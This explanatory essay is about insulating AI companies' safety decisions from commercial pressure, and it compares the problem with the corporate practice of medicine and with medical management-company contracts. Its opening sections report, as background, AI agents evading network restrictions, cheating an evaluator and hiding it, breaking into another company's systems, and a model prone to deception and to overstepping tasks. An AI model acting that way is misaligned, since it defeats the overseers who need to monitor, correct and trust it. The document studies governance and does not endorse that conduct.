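# Insulating safety judgments from commercial control inside AI companies

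## How commercial pressure reaches a safety decision

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release, and they lose revenue when they decide it isn't. Some have tried to separate the safety judgment from the people who gain most from a launch. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit board committee that can stop a release, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust that elects most of the directors. The problem is much older than AI. Doctors, auditors and newspaper editors also make judgments that others would pay to influence, and their fields have made rules against it, with mixed success.

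In September 2026, OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, despite commercial pressure to go ahead. The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its task. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026) adds that it did so without checking back for further instructions. OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the day after the news broke, users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and any rival could use the delay to get ahead.

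OpenAI could release the model anyway, hold it while engineers added safeguards, or drop it. It dropped the release and kept the base model for later versions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Jackson thought that OpenAI had probably made the right call, but that relying on AI companies to keep making the right call was "idiotic".

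### Where the decisions arise, and who makes them

Most safety decisions come well before a launch date. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company did this because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because a coming model, Astra, looked as if it might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI reports that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about a fifth of what it monitored. A pause in training doesn't reduce sales immediately,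 but it can delay the products that depend on it.

Internal use is easier to overlook because no customer or launch forces a review. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and testing, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Now, when OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call engineers from the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which means interrupting their colleagues' work.

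Release, the stage outsiders see, is rarely a plain yes or no. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that it planned to open the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers first. It released the model two days later, on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

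After an incident, a company has to decide what to shut down, what to change and whom to tell. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, OpenAI's own staff first triage and investigate the incident, and the company then determines whether it has a duty to report it. Disclosure can cost the company money, so this safety decision, like the others, is subject to commercial pressure. Jackson complains that OpenAI seemingly waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

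OpenAI's written rules are fairly clear about who makes the final decision on safety. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts "final decisions" with the leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next frontier model in November 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January. At other companies, it is often hard to tell who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published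 safety rules of twelve developers and found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. Most of the companies had also hedged significant steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider".

So the people who decide are, as far as anyone outside can see, mostly executives who also answer for revenue.

### Firewalls and the six channels of influence

A firewall here means a set of rules to stop people with a commercial interest from controlling a particular judgment, called the protected decision. This could be a diagnosis, an audit opinion, a news story, or a model release. A sales director may still argue for a launch, and may be right, but the firewall should prevent the director from getting the launch by any means other than argument.

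There are six such means, or channels of influence.

1. Appointment and dismissal: a chief executive replaces a head of safety who keeps recommending delay.
2. Pay and ownership: a safety reviewer holds company shares that lose value when a launch slips.
3. Budget and staff: a company breaks up the team that runs the tests, as the Financial Times reported that OpenAI did to its preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
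4. Information: product managers choose which test results reach the board, and send them the night before it meets.
5. The power to write the rules: in April 2025 OpenAI changed its rules so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported.
6. The power to abolish the firewall: investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on terms that turned the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit structure, according to Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*.

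Blocking one form of commercial pressure may only lead a company to use another. For example, a company that cannot dismiss its safety officer can still halve the officer's staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer as a model the way NASA checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. NASA uses a separate team with its own managers and budget, because any one of these three protections alone would still leave the team open to pressure.

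The power to write safety rules is easy to underrate, because even an honest reviewer will give the commercial answer if somebody has already written it into the rule. Until it changed its rules in April 2025, OpenAI's stated policy was to release nothing above "medium" risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the same rules again in August 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. The safeguards OpenAI announced alongside the second rewrite were stricter, so this power can be used to tighten rules as well as loosen them, but the company wrote the rules itself both times. Executives and the general counsel, as well as safety staff, can propose changes to OpenAI's newer governance framework. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the board's safety committee "for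 oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's consent.

A firewall can remove the profit motive from a safety decision, but not the pressure of competition between laboratories. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while the world gets no safer. A trustee with no shares and a guaranteed job might find that consideration as persuasive as a chief executive does.

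Commercial pressure can also favour delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and two months earlier Jackson had seen signs that investors disliked talk of danger. Still, a firewall should keep commercial pressure out of safety decisions even when that pressure favours delay. A company that holds a model back because investors approve is still letting the market influence its decision, and it has no reason to hold back the next model if investors change their minds.

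### What insulation is not

Whoever profits from a safety decision can control it even when the decision is made with expertise, accountability and transparency. People often propose these as remedies for commercial pressure, and each is worth having, but even together they may leave that control in place.

Sharma (2025) blames bad AI systems on engineers who either do not know how to build better ones or "are told not to", and proposes licensing engineers. Training and examinations can teach engineers what they do not know, but an engineer who knows better and is ordered to do otherwise needs protection from the person giving the orders. A licence provides that protection only if it comes with a duty that overrides the employer's instructions and a professional body willing to enforce it.

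Accountability means answering for the decision afterwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules already require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment in reports on their models. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish having to explain a decision, which they call answerability, from facing consequences for it, which accountability also requires. Either can influence a chief executive who expects to have to defend a launch, but the chief executive still makes the decision.

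Transparency means showing the decision and the evidence to others. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, both classic firewall devices. These protect the assessors' judgment, but not the separate decision to release a model. A month earlier, Rosenbacke and colleagues had written that in most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

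### Directors and the public benefit corporation

Company law affects safety decisions because executives answer to a board of directors, whose duties are set by law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts rarely second-guess an informed and honest business judgment, so even an ordinary board can delay a dangerous product if it connects the delay to the company's long-term value.

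Both companies have chosen a looser form, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects, and which must report on its progress. But as Ebrahim points out, the board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so members of the public can't. The form therefore gives directors more legal room to choose safety over profit, but it doesn't require them to do so in any given case or give the decision to anyone else. Shareholders still ordinarily elect the directors, so they can exert commercial pressure through appointments unless the company adds something to prevent it.

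### Why medicine, auditing and journalism

Medicine, auditing and journalism share two features with AI safety: whoever pays profits from one answer, and outsiders cannot easily check it. A clinic's owner earns more if the doctor orders a scan, and the patient cannot easily tell whether it was necessary. Many US states have responded with the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, which DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026) describes as a bar on unlicensed entities employing licensed professionals or controlling their clinical decisions. A company pays the auditor who examines its books, and investors see only the signed opinion. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and neither firm survived. In journalism, an owner or advertiser may want a story dropped, and readers are unlikely to find out that it existed. One response has been to change who owns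 the newspaper. The Philadelphia Inquirer, a public benefit corporation since 2016, belongs to a nonprofit institute.

A buyer can judge whether an AI model writes good code, but even its developer struggles to tell whether it will deceive its users when the stakes are high.

The comparison has limits. Doctors and auditors can appeal to licences, established standards and a body of professional opinion, whereas researchers inside the AI laboratories have called the science of controlling these systems inadequate. Outside capital also does some good, so restricting it has drawbacks. In the current debate among lawyers over investor ownership of law firms, supporters expect it to widen access to justice, while Mortazavi warns in *What Lawyers Could Learn from the Corporate Practice of Medicine* that it could compromise lawyers' autonomy and their duties to clients.

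### The case against insulation

The people appointed to guard safety decisions may know too little about the company. Those further from it have less to gain from it, but they usually also know less about it, and they rely on evidence from the organisation they are supposed to check. Giving them staff and access can reduce this problem, but someone has to pay for both.

Insulated supervisors may also be unaccountable, since nobody can correct them if nobody can dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want stronger supervisors, concede that the question of who guards the guardians is never finally settled. Investors have a particular grievance. By Ebrahim's account, Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 without a seat on the nonprofit board that governed it. People who bear the losses have some claim to a voice, and if a company refuses them one, they can demand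 other terms or invest elsewhere. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue more broadly that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. By that reasoning, a small body with a veto over a major technology is itself a concentration of power.

Guardians may also be wrong, probably by being too cautious. People will blame a guardian for years for approving a harmful model, but hardly anyone will blame one for blocking a useful model. Surgeons can similarly keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. Holding back a model like Astra also harms people, because the ability to find security flaws helps those trying to fix them as well. OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

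Sceptics of firewalls can also point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which executives held back despite strong commercial reasons to ship it. This was only one decision, though, and waiting was easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale.

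## Medicine: reserving clinical decisions for licensed doctors

The corporate practice of medicine doctrine is about a century old. It treats certain decisions as the practice of medicine, which is illegal without a doctor's licence. Most American states have some version of it, according to the health policy organisation United States of Care (2026), though the versions differ widely.

At its strictest, the doctrine bars people and companies without a medical licence from owning a medical practice, as well as from employing doctors or controlling treatment. Doctors often cannot legally share their fees with unlicensed businesses either. The law firm Buchalter (2015) notes that this often rules out paying a manager a percentage of a practice's revenue.

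In California, a company can break the law by keeping the right to control a medical practice, even if it never gives a doctor an order. The California Attorney General (2026), in a brief to a state appeal court, cites a 2015 ruling that depended on whether the unlicensed party "exercises or has retained the right to exercise control" over the practice. A doctor who knows that the owner could step in may decide as the owner would want, even if the owner never intervenes.

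### How the ban grew out of licensing

The legal argument is that a state licenses only people who have shown the necessary education, training and character. A corporation can't show any of these, so it can't hold a licence. If it employs a doctor, the law treats the doctor's acts as the corporation's own, so the corporation is practising medicine without a licence.

Courts disagreed about that last step. Nebraska's supreme court rejected it in 1905, holding that "[m]aking contracts is not practicing medicine" and that collecting the payment isn't either. Illinois accepted it in the 1930s, as the Illinois Supreme Court later recounted in *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center* (1997). A dentist named Allison had left a corporation that ran a dental practice and opened an office across the street. The corporation sued to enforce a non-compete clause and lost in 1935 because it had been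 practising dentistry illegally.

A year later the same court ended United Medical Service's right to run a low-cost clinic, even though licensed doctors gave all the treatment there. The judges ruled this way because the company itself had no licence and could never get one.

In 1938, California's supreme court ruled that a company could not avoid the ban by paying its doctors as independent contractors. Pacific Health Corporation had done this and argued that it was merely supplying competent physicians. The court called this a "technical distinction", since the doctors' loyalties were just as divided as employees' would be.

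Only a few legislatures explicitly banned the corporate practice of medicine. Judges mostly inferred the ban from licensing laws, and the Texas Medical Board, in *Exceptions to Corporate Practice of Medicine Doctrine*, still derives it from several provisions in the state's Medical Practice Act. Medical boards, which discipline doctors, publish guidance on what counts as a violation, and attorneys general issue opinions. Courts don't have to follow either, but they give both some weight.

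### Patients' safety and doctors' incomes

The doctrine's official purpose is to protect patients. In *Garcia v. Texas State Board of Medical Examiners* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas traced such laws to public anger at untrained healers and sellers of snake oil. California's attorney general said in 1982 that a commercial employer standing between doctor and patient would divide the doctor's loyalties.

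Doctors also had money at stake. A company that employs doctors can undercut those who work for themselves and bargain down the salaries of those it employs. *Corporate Medicine*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, links the doctrine to an ethical code against both quackery and "the commercial exploitation of physicians".

The Garcia case makes the second motive hard to dismiss. In 1972 a group in San Antonio tried to set up a nonprofit corporation that would hire doctors on salary to treat Mexican-American, Black and other low-income residents. None of the founders was a doctor, so the Texas secretary of state refused to register the corporation. The founders sued, arguing that the law protected a self-perpetuating monopoly at the expense of the poor. The judges agreed that the country was gravely short of doctors and needed cheaper care, but they upheld the law. They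 asked who would choose the medical staff if there were no doctors on the board, and "Where do budget considerations end and patient care begin?" They said that if the public wanted clinics run by laypeople, it could ask the legislature to allow them.

The founders had some grounds for suspicion. Six months before the ruling, *A little conflict of interest music, please* (Cox, 1974) reported that one man, Sam V. Stone, decided who could set up nonprofit health corporations in Texas. The state's medical board paid Stone $800 a month as its outside lawyer. He was also a registered lobbyist for the Texas Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors. The association was still defending the ban a generation later. Its *2007 Legislative Compendium* (Texas Medical Association, 2007) reported that it had blocked attempts in 2005 and 2007 to let some hospitals, including rural ones, employ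 doctors.

Doctors can sincerely believe that corporate employment is bad for patients and also gain from a ban on it, so none of this proves that protecting patients was a pretext. But a profession that controls a firewall can use it to keep out competitors, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when it does.

### What a violation costs

A company that breaks the rule can lose its contracts, as the dental corporation did, or its right to operate, as United Medical Service did. Practising medicine without a licence is also a crime in California. States sometimes get money as well. DLA Piper reports that Carbon Health, a clinic business, reached a $4.5 million settlement in a Californian case over its management structure and other alleged abuses.

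The doctor is liable too. William Steinsmith carried out disability evaluations as the only doctor at a San Francisco clinic, knowing that people without medical licences owned part of it. In 1997 the state's medical board cited him for aiding the unlicensed practice of medicine. A lower court told the board to withdraw the citation, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that order in *Steinsmith v. Medical Board* (2000), even though the lay owners had handled only the clinic's business affairs.

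A board can impose harsher penalties than a citation. The Texas Court of Civil Appeals' *Rockett v. Texas State Board of Medical Examiners* (1956) concerned a doctor whose licence the board had cancelled. In Garcia, the judges cited that case for the general rule that a doctor may lose the right to practise if a corporation employs the doctor and keeps the patients' fees.

### Decisions that only a doctor may make

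A ban on "controlling clinical judgment" would be easy to evade if nobody specified what it covered. The Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* lists decisions reserved for licensed doctors, and about half of them look like ordinary management. The table gives an example of how an owner might otherwise use each one.

| Decision reserved for a doctor | How an owner could use it for profit |
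|---|---|
| Which diagnostic tests a condition calls for | Order more of the tests that pay well |
| Whether to refer a patient or consult a specialist | Keep paying patients within the business |
| The patient's overall care and treatment options | Steer patients to the most profitable treatment |
| How many patients a doctor sees in a given period, and how many hours the doctor works | Shorten appointments |
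| Hiring and firing clinical staff on grounds of competence | Replace doctors who are thorough but slow |
| The terms on which doctors contract with insurers | Turn away patients whose insurers pay less |
| Coding and billing | Bill a simple visit as a complicated one |
| Approval of equipment and supplies | Buy a costly scanner and expect doctors to fill it |
| Ownership and contents of medical records | Make it harder for a doctor to leave |

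Doctors may take advice from managers on the business items, but they may not delegate the final decision. The board also forbids some structures outright. For example, a spa can't legally offer Botox injections by hiring a doctor as "medical director" if the doctor doesn't own the practice.

The list includes business decisions because they can determine clinical ones. Suppose a manager controls only a clinic's rent, number of nurses and opening hours. If the clinic has two doctors and needs forty visits a day to cover its costs, the manager has more or less fixed the length of an appointment without setting the schedule. An AI company could constrain a safety team in the same way by letting it choose its own tests but not its computing budget.

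Yet almost any spending decision in a clinic affects patients somehow, and doctors aren't especially good at negotiating leases. A California court conceded in 1987, in a passage the state's Attorney General quotes, that it is "not always possible" to separate a practice's business side from its professional side. California deals with this by forbidding lay ownership altogether, so it didn't help Steinsmith that the clinic's lay owners had kept to the business side.

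Texas courts have paid more attention to who actually controls the practice. The Texas Medical Association describes a case in which a hospital referred patients to a doctor and took a quarter of the doctor's net income. The court allowed it because the doctor exercised independent judgment and set and collected the fees. In 1986, according to the legal publisher Mondaq, a Texas court ruled against managers who kept 67% of the profits and effectively controlled the medical side. Looking at actual control is fairer to harmless arrangements than banning ownership, but it is much harder to check because somebody has to find out what goes on inside each clinic.

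### Hospitals, health plans and other exceptions

The doctrine is hard to reconcile with hospitals, which are usually corporations and depend on doctors. The Illinois courts had to settle the matter in the Berlin case. Richard Berlin signed a five-year contract with a nonprofit hospital in 1992, resigned in 1994 with three days' notice, and went to work for a competitor about a mile away. The contract barred him from competing within fifty miles for two years. Berlin argued that the whole contract was void because a corporation couldn't employ a doctor, and two lower courts agreed.

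The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. The majority reasoned that the hospital had its own state licence and an independent duty to its patients, and that having a separate medical staff responsible for the quality of care reduced the danger of lay control. Two judges dissented, arguing that the legislature had left the ban in place for sixty years and that hospitals could let independent doctors treat patients there without employing them.

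Berlin had never complained that the hospital's managers interfered with treatment and, like Allison, was using the doctrine to get out of a promise not to compete. The American Medical Association supported Berlin and the American Hospital Association supported the hospital, as one would expect from their members' interests.

The majority's reasoning matters beyond hospitals because it allows professional judgment to be separated from commercial control within a single organisation. A corporation may employ professionals if a body of their peers inside it controls the quality of their work and the corporation is accountable for the outcome. AI companies employ their safety researchers, so they could adopt this arrangement more easily than a ban on employing them.

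California has been stricter. It exempts medical schools, nonprofit community clinics and some health maintenance organisations (insurers that also provide care). But the ban still prevents most of the state's hospitals from employing doctors, according to a report (BRG, 2022) published by the California Hospital Association, which wants more freedom to hire. A 2016 law let certain rural hospitals employ doctors and bill for their services, in the hope of attracting doctors to areas with shortages. Weintraub's *Happy New Year To California's Rural Hospitals* (2017) adds that more than half of the states allowed hospitals to employ doctors by then.

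Texas also made exceptions. Its legislature lets approved nonprofit organisations employ doctors if only doctors founded them and sit on their boards. It has separate rules for certain migrant, community and homeless health centres, which are close to what the San Antonio group had wanted.

### Weak enforcement

For long stretches, hardly anyone enforced the doctrine. When Berlin's case reached the Illinois Supreme Court in 1997, the judges apparently found no Illinois court that had applied the medical ban since the United Medical Service ruling of 1936. Many states ignore corporate arrangements as long as the doctor technically works for a group of doctors that contracts with the corporation, according to the LSU Law Center's *Corporate Practice of Medicine*. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, says lay ownership is prohibited only in name. Mortazavi concludes that state regulation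 has failed to protect professional ethics in medicine from market pressure.

Some states are exceptions. DLA Piper reports that North Carolina's medical board handles an estimated 30 to 40 cases a year that are mainly about corporate practice. Several states have also recently passed tougher laws aimed at investors and the management companies they own.

Enforcement is difficult partly because violations are hard to see. A patient who gets a ten-minute appointment doesn't know who set its length. The doctor usually does, but reporting a clinic's illegal owners means admitting to having worked for them. Punishing doctors gives the rule its force, but it also discourages the best witnesses from coming forward.

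### Whether the ban keeps prices up

Economists mainly object that the doctrine restricts competition. If only doctors can own practices, anyone with a cheaper way of organising care has to be a doctor or find one, and can't have outside shareholders. The Mercatus Center argues that extending the doctrine from treatment to management holds back business models that might lower costs and improve care. *How Government Policy Is Consolidating the Practice of Medicine* (Winegarden, 2026) argues that tightening the laws weakens independent doctors, strengthens hospitals and raises costs. That is plausible where hospitals are exempt, because a small practice that needs capital and can't take it from an investor may sell itself to the local hospital.

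Supporters can reply that investors haven't made care cheap. The California Attorney General cites studies in which prices rose by 11% in dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology after private equity firms bought practices. These firms pool investors' money to buy businesses, usually hoping to sell them at a profit within a few years. Fuse Brown and Hall (2024) think private equity's arrival in medicine is risky enough to justify an immediate legal response, but they would first fix the market failures and payment loopholes that make the purchases profitable, and only then restrict the investment itself. They treat the doctrine as one of several tools, including competition law and fraud prosecution.

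These price rises are evidence against the idea that corporate money reliably lowers costs. But they show little about low-cost clinics like United Medical Service's or nonprofits like the one in San Antonio, and the economists' complaint seems strongest for these providers. In both cases the ban stopped a cheaper service, and the courts didn't require evidence that its doctors had treated anyone badly.

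A comparison of patients' health and costs in states with strict and lax laws would help most, but no such study seems to exist. Such a comparison would be hard to do well, because a strict law that nobody enforces may have much the same effect as no law.

### What gives a doctor's refusal its force

According to the Medical Board of California (2011), the ban is meant to ensure that anyone who makes decisions affecting care understands what those decisions mean for the quality of care, has an ethical obligation to put the patient first, and is subject to discipline by the board.

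A clinic's owner can dismiss a doctor who refuses to rush patients, but the doctor can work elsewhere. A doctor who lets the owner run the practice risks losing their licence and their career. The licence therefore makes refusing the safer choice if the doctor thinks the licensing board might find out.

Doctors know what to refuse because they owe a duty to a particular patient, whose interests are usually clear enough to weigh against the owner's. But a researcher who tests a dangerous AI model doesn't know most of the people it might harm, and some of those people would benefit from its release.

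An outside board matters because someone other than the employer has to judge whether the doctor behaved properly. In a 1932 case about a dental business, California's supreme court said that if the state licensed only the employees, the owner could violate every professional standard and no regulator could discipline him, while the dentist could plead that he was a mere employee. Banning unlicensed owners closed that gap. AI safety researchers need no licence, so a company that overrules them breaks no rule of this kind.

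Even a well-enforced ban doesn't remove the doctor's own financial interest. A doctor who owns a practice earns more by ordering more tests, just as an outside investor would, and the doctrine allows it. Other laws have to address that incentive. California, for instance, makes it a crime to pay or accept a reward for referring patients, punishable by a fine of up to $50,000, imprisonment or both.

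## Management companies: how control returns by contract

Investors who can't own a medical practice can still own a management services organization (MSO), a company that runs the practice's non-medical work. The MSO handles payroll, billing, premises and recruitment for a fee, while a doctor owns the practice and makes the medical decisions. The American Medical Association's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine* cites an analysis in which the number of private equity firms investing in physician practices rose from 75 in 2012 to 484 in 2021. Investors in accounting firms now use a similar arrangement.

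DLA Piper considers the model viable in every state. Whether the doctor stays in charge depends on the contracts between the two businesses, which can give the management company nearly everything the doctrine is supposed to deny it.

### The contracts, one by one

The law requires a doctor to own the practice but doesn't require anyone independent to choose that doctor, so a management company can set up the practice itself and pick the owner, known in the trade as a friendly physician. A group of Oregon doctors sued one such company in 2026, and Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the usual method. The company finds a doctor, helps them get a licence in the state and installs them as sole owner. The doctor may hold licences in dozens of states and never visit the practice. The company therefore controls appointment, the first channel of influence,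 before the practice opens.

The management agreement comes next. Hooper Lundy's *Oregon Imposes Major Restrictions on PC-MSO Models (SB 951)* (2025) describes a typical one as covering "turnkey" services and often the practice's software too. It opens the channel of budget and staff. At Carbon Health, the clinic business that settled with California, the company had kept complete authority over advertising, negotiations with insurers, the choice of equipment, and the hiring, firing and pay of doctors, DLA Piper reports. Such agreements can also cut off information. North Carolina's medical board looks for clauses that restrict the doctor's hold on the medical records and the bank accounts, since an owner who can't see the accounts can't tell whether a cut is necessary. (OpenAI's nonprofit has a services agreement with the company it oversees, which raises a similar question about dependence.)

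The type of fee determines whether the company profits from more treatment. If it takes a share of the practice's revenue, it earns more from every scan the doctors order, whereas a flat fee stays the same however many they order. For this reason, DLA Piper rates flat fees, and fees that cover costs plus a fixed margin, as less risky legally. The fee can also replace a dividend, because the company can't lawfully own the practice's profits but can charge enough to leave none.

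Many practices also owe their management company money. Carbon Health's practices could borrow only from the management company, at above-market interest, and gave it first claim on their assets. A lender in that position controls the budget in a bad year, when the doctors are least able to refuse.

The most powerful contract governs what happens to the doctor's shares. Lawyers call it a continuity agreement, an assignable option or a stock transfer agreement. As the California Attorney General explains, the doctor can't sell the practice without the company's approval, while the company can end its contract with the doctor at any time. The shares then pass to another doctor the company chooses. The doctor can't replace the company without losing the practice. This gives the company back the power to dismiss the doctor. It also lets the company in effect abolish the firewall, because it can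 replace an owner if it dislikes how they use their independence. Some agreements add that the company will obey all applicable laws. The Attorney General doubts that this helps, since courts give a specific clause priority over a general one.

Some agreements also let the management company pass its rights to whoever buys its assets, so the doctor can't know who will hold these powers later. California's medical board listed this as a warning sign in 2011.

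Finally, some clauses bind the doctors personally. A non-compete clause stops a doctor who leaves from working nearby, which makes dismissal a much more serious threat. A non-disparagement clause stops doctors from criticising the company, so patients and regulators are less likely to hear about problems. The preamble to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 951* (2025) says that some businesses had used both kinds of clause to silence criticism of how they operate.

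### An invented practice

Suppose a practice earns $10 million a year. It spends $6 million on clinical costs, including the doctors' salaries, and pays the remaining $4 million to a management company as a fee. The one doctor who owns all the shares receives no profit, and the management company can transfer the shares to another doctor for $100.

Now the doctors decide that appointments are too short. Longer ones would mean fewer patients, and revenue would fall to $9 million. If the fee is fixed, the practice would be $1 million short. If the fee is 40% of revenue, it would fall by $400,000 and the practice would still be $600,000 short. The practice has no reserves, so either way it would have to ask the management company for a loan.

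The company can influence appointments without mentioning them, either by declining to lend or by spending $100 to install a more accommodating owner. It can do this even though every document may give the doctor sole authority over clinical decisions. The doctor can foresee this and will probably leave the appointments as they are.

Whether a $4 million fee is fair depends on what the services cost the company to provide. If they cost $3.8 million, the practice may be getting a fair deal, but if they cost $2 million, half the fee is really profit for the company. North Carolina's investigators therefore examine the practice's finances, including how its total revenue compares with the profit the owner may keep. In this example the owner keeps none, and so could own the practice without caring much how it does.

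### Why doctors sign

Running a medical practice involves a lot of nonmedical work. The trade association AmSpa argues in *OREGON Bill Restricts MSOs* that management companies free doctors to treat patients instead of doing paperwork. These companies also provide capital. A practice that needs new equipment or software may have few other sources of money, especially where outsiders can't buy its shares.

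Even the share-transfer clause has a legitimate use. If the owner dies or loses their licence, the practice has no lawful owner, and its staff, patients and lenders need one quickly. DLA Piper warns that without enforceable succession rights, lenders may see these businesses as riskier and private investment in healthcare may shrink.

The California Medical Association told a court in 2026 that friendly-physician arrangements are "common and can be useful", and it opposed banning them outright. It wants courts to decide case by case whether the company has too much control. The American Medical Association has been warier. In June 2026 it adopted a policy against arrangements that give unlicensed businesses even indirect control of a practice.

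A company can supply capital and do the paperwork without the power to replace the practice's owner at will. An agreement could name the successor in advance or let the practice's other doctors choose one. DLA Piper recommends both to its clients. Investors would then bear more risk and might charge the practice more for their money, but they would not necessarily all leave.

### What courts and agencies have made of the contracts

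Courts have generally allowed high fees and objected to control. In *Epic Medical Management v. Paquette* (2015), a California doctor ended his agreement with a management company and then challenged its fee as illegal. The state's Court of Appeal upheld an arbitrator's award to the company, even though the fee had in practice been a share of the doctor's revenue. California allows such fees if they match the value of the services. The Attorney General now relies on the right-to-control test from the same ruling.

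The American Academy of Emergency Medicine's physician group sued Envision, a large company that staffed emergency departments, in California, seeking a ruling on the whole management-company model. According to JD Supra's *A Friendly Reminder*, the court concluded that the group's allegations, if proven, showed "classic CPOM violations" (CPOM stands for the corporate practice of medicine). Envision filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and the suit ended without a trial.

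The question came up again in *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*. The law firm Benesch recounts that a management company backed by private equity took over a practice from its owner, Dr. Surrey, and had Surrey sign two agreements. One let the company end Surrey's consulting contract for any reason. The other let it replace Surrey as owner once that contract ended. In 2024, after the two sides fell out, a Los Angeles judge observed that a company with such rights "may simply replace any doctor-owner at will", and ordered a receiver to oversee the practice.

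On appeal, both sides asked for a more permissive standard than the judge's. The Attorney General argued for the stricter one in a brief supporting neither party. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026. Benesch notes that no court has directly decided whether merely holding the right to replace the owner breaks the law. If it does, many existing practices are illegal.

Regulators have achieved more through settlements. Carbon Health's required it to restructure as well as pay a penalty. Aspen Dental, which manages dental practices, accepted a court order that bars it from setting clinicians' pay, directing their schedules or charging fees based on revenue. It must also negotiate its services and fees in writing with the practices' owners every year. The company paid $2 million in penalties and $300,000 to consumers, and agreed to three years of monitoring. Both cases included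 other alleged abuses, such as misleading advertising, so it is hard to tell how much of either penalty was for control alone.

### The Oregon and California laws of 2025

Oregon and California each passed a law in 2025 that bans particular contract terms, so a court no longer has to infer control from the whole arrangement. Oregon's SB 951 is much stricter. The table includes the changes Oregon made weeks later in *House Bill 3410* (2025).

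| | Oregon, SB 951 | California, SB 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Management companies and their shareholders, directors, managers, staff and contractors | Private equity groups and hedge funds, and in part companies they control |
| Ownership | They may not hold a majority of the practice's shares, finance the purchase of a majority, vote shares by proxy, issue shares or pay dividends on them | No new rule |
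| Replacing the owner | Restrictions on selling or transferring shares only for listed causes | No explicit rule |
| Running the practice | No final say over doctors' hiring, pay or schedules, staffing levels, length of visits, clinical standards, coding, billing policy, prices or contracts with insurers, if this affects care | No interference with tests, referrals, treatment, patient numbers or hours; no control over records, hiring on competence, terms with insurers, coding, billing or equipment |
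| Advertising | Not under the management company's name, if this affects care | No new rule |
| Non-compete clauses | Void, with exceptions | Void in management contracts and asset sales, except a genuine sale of a business |
| Gagging clauses | Mostly void while the doctor works there | Void if they bar comment on care, ethics or ways of raising revenue |
| Start | 1 January 2026 for new arrangements, 1 January 2029 for existing ones | 1 January 2026 |
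| Enforcement | Lawsuits by doctors and practices | Injunctions sought by the attorney general |

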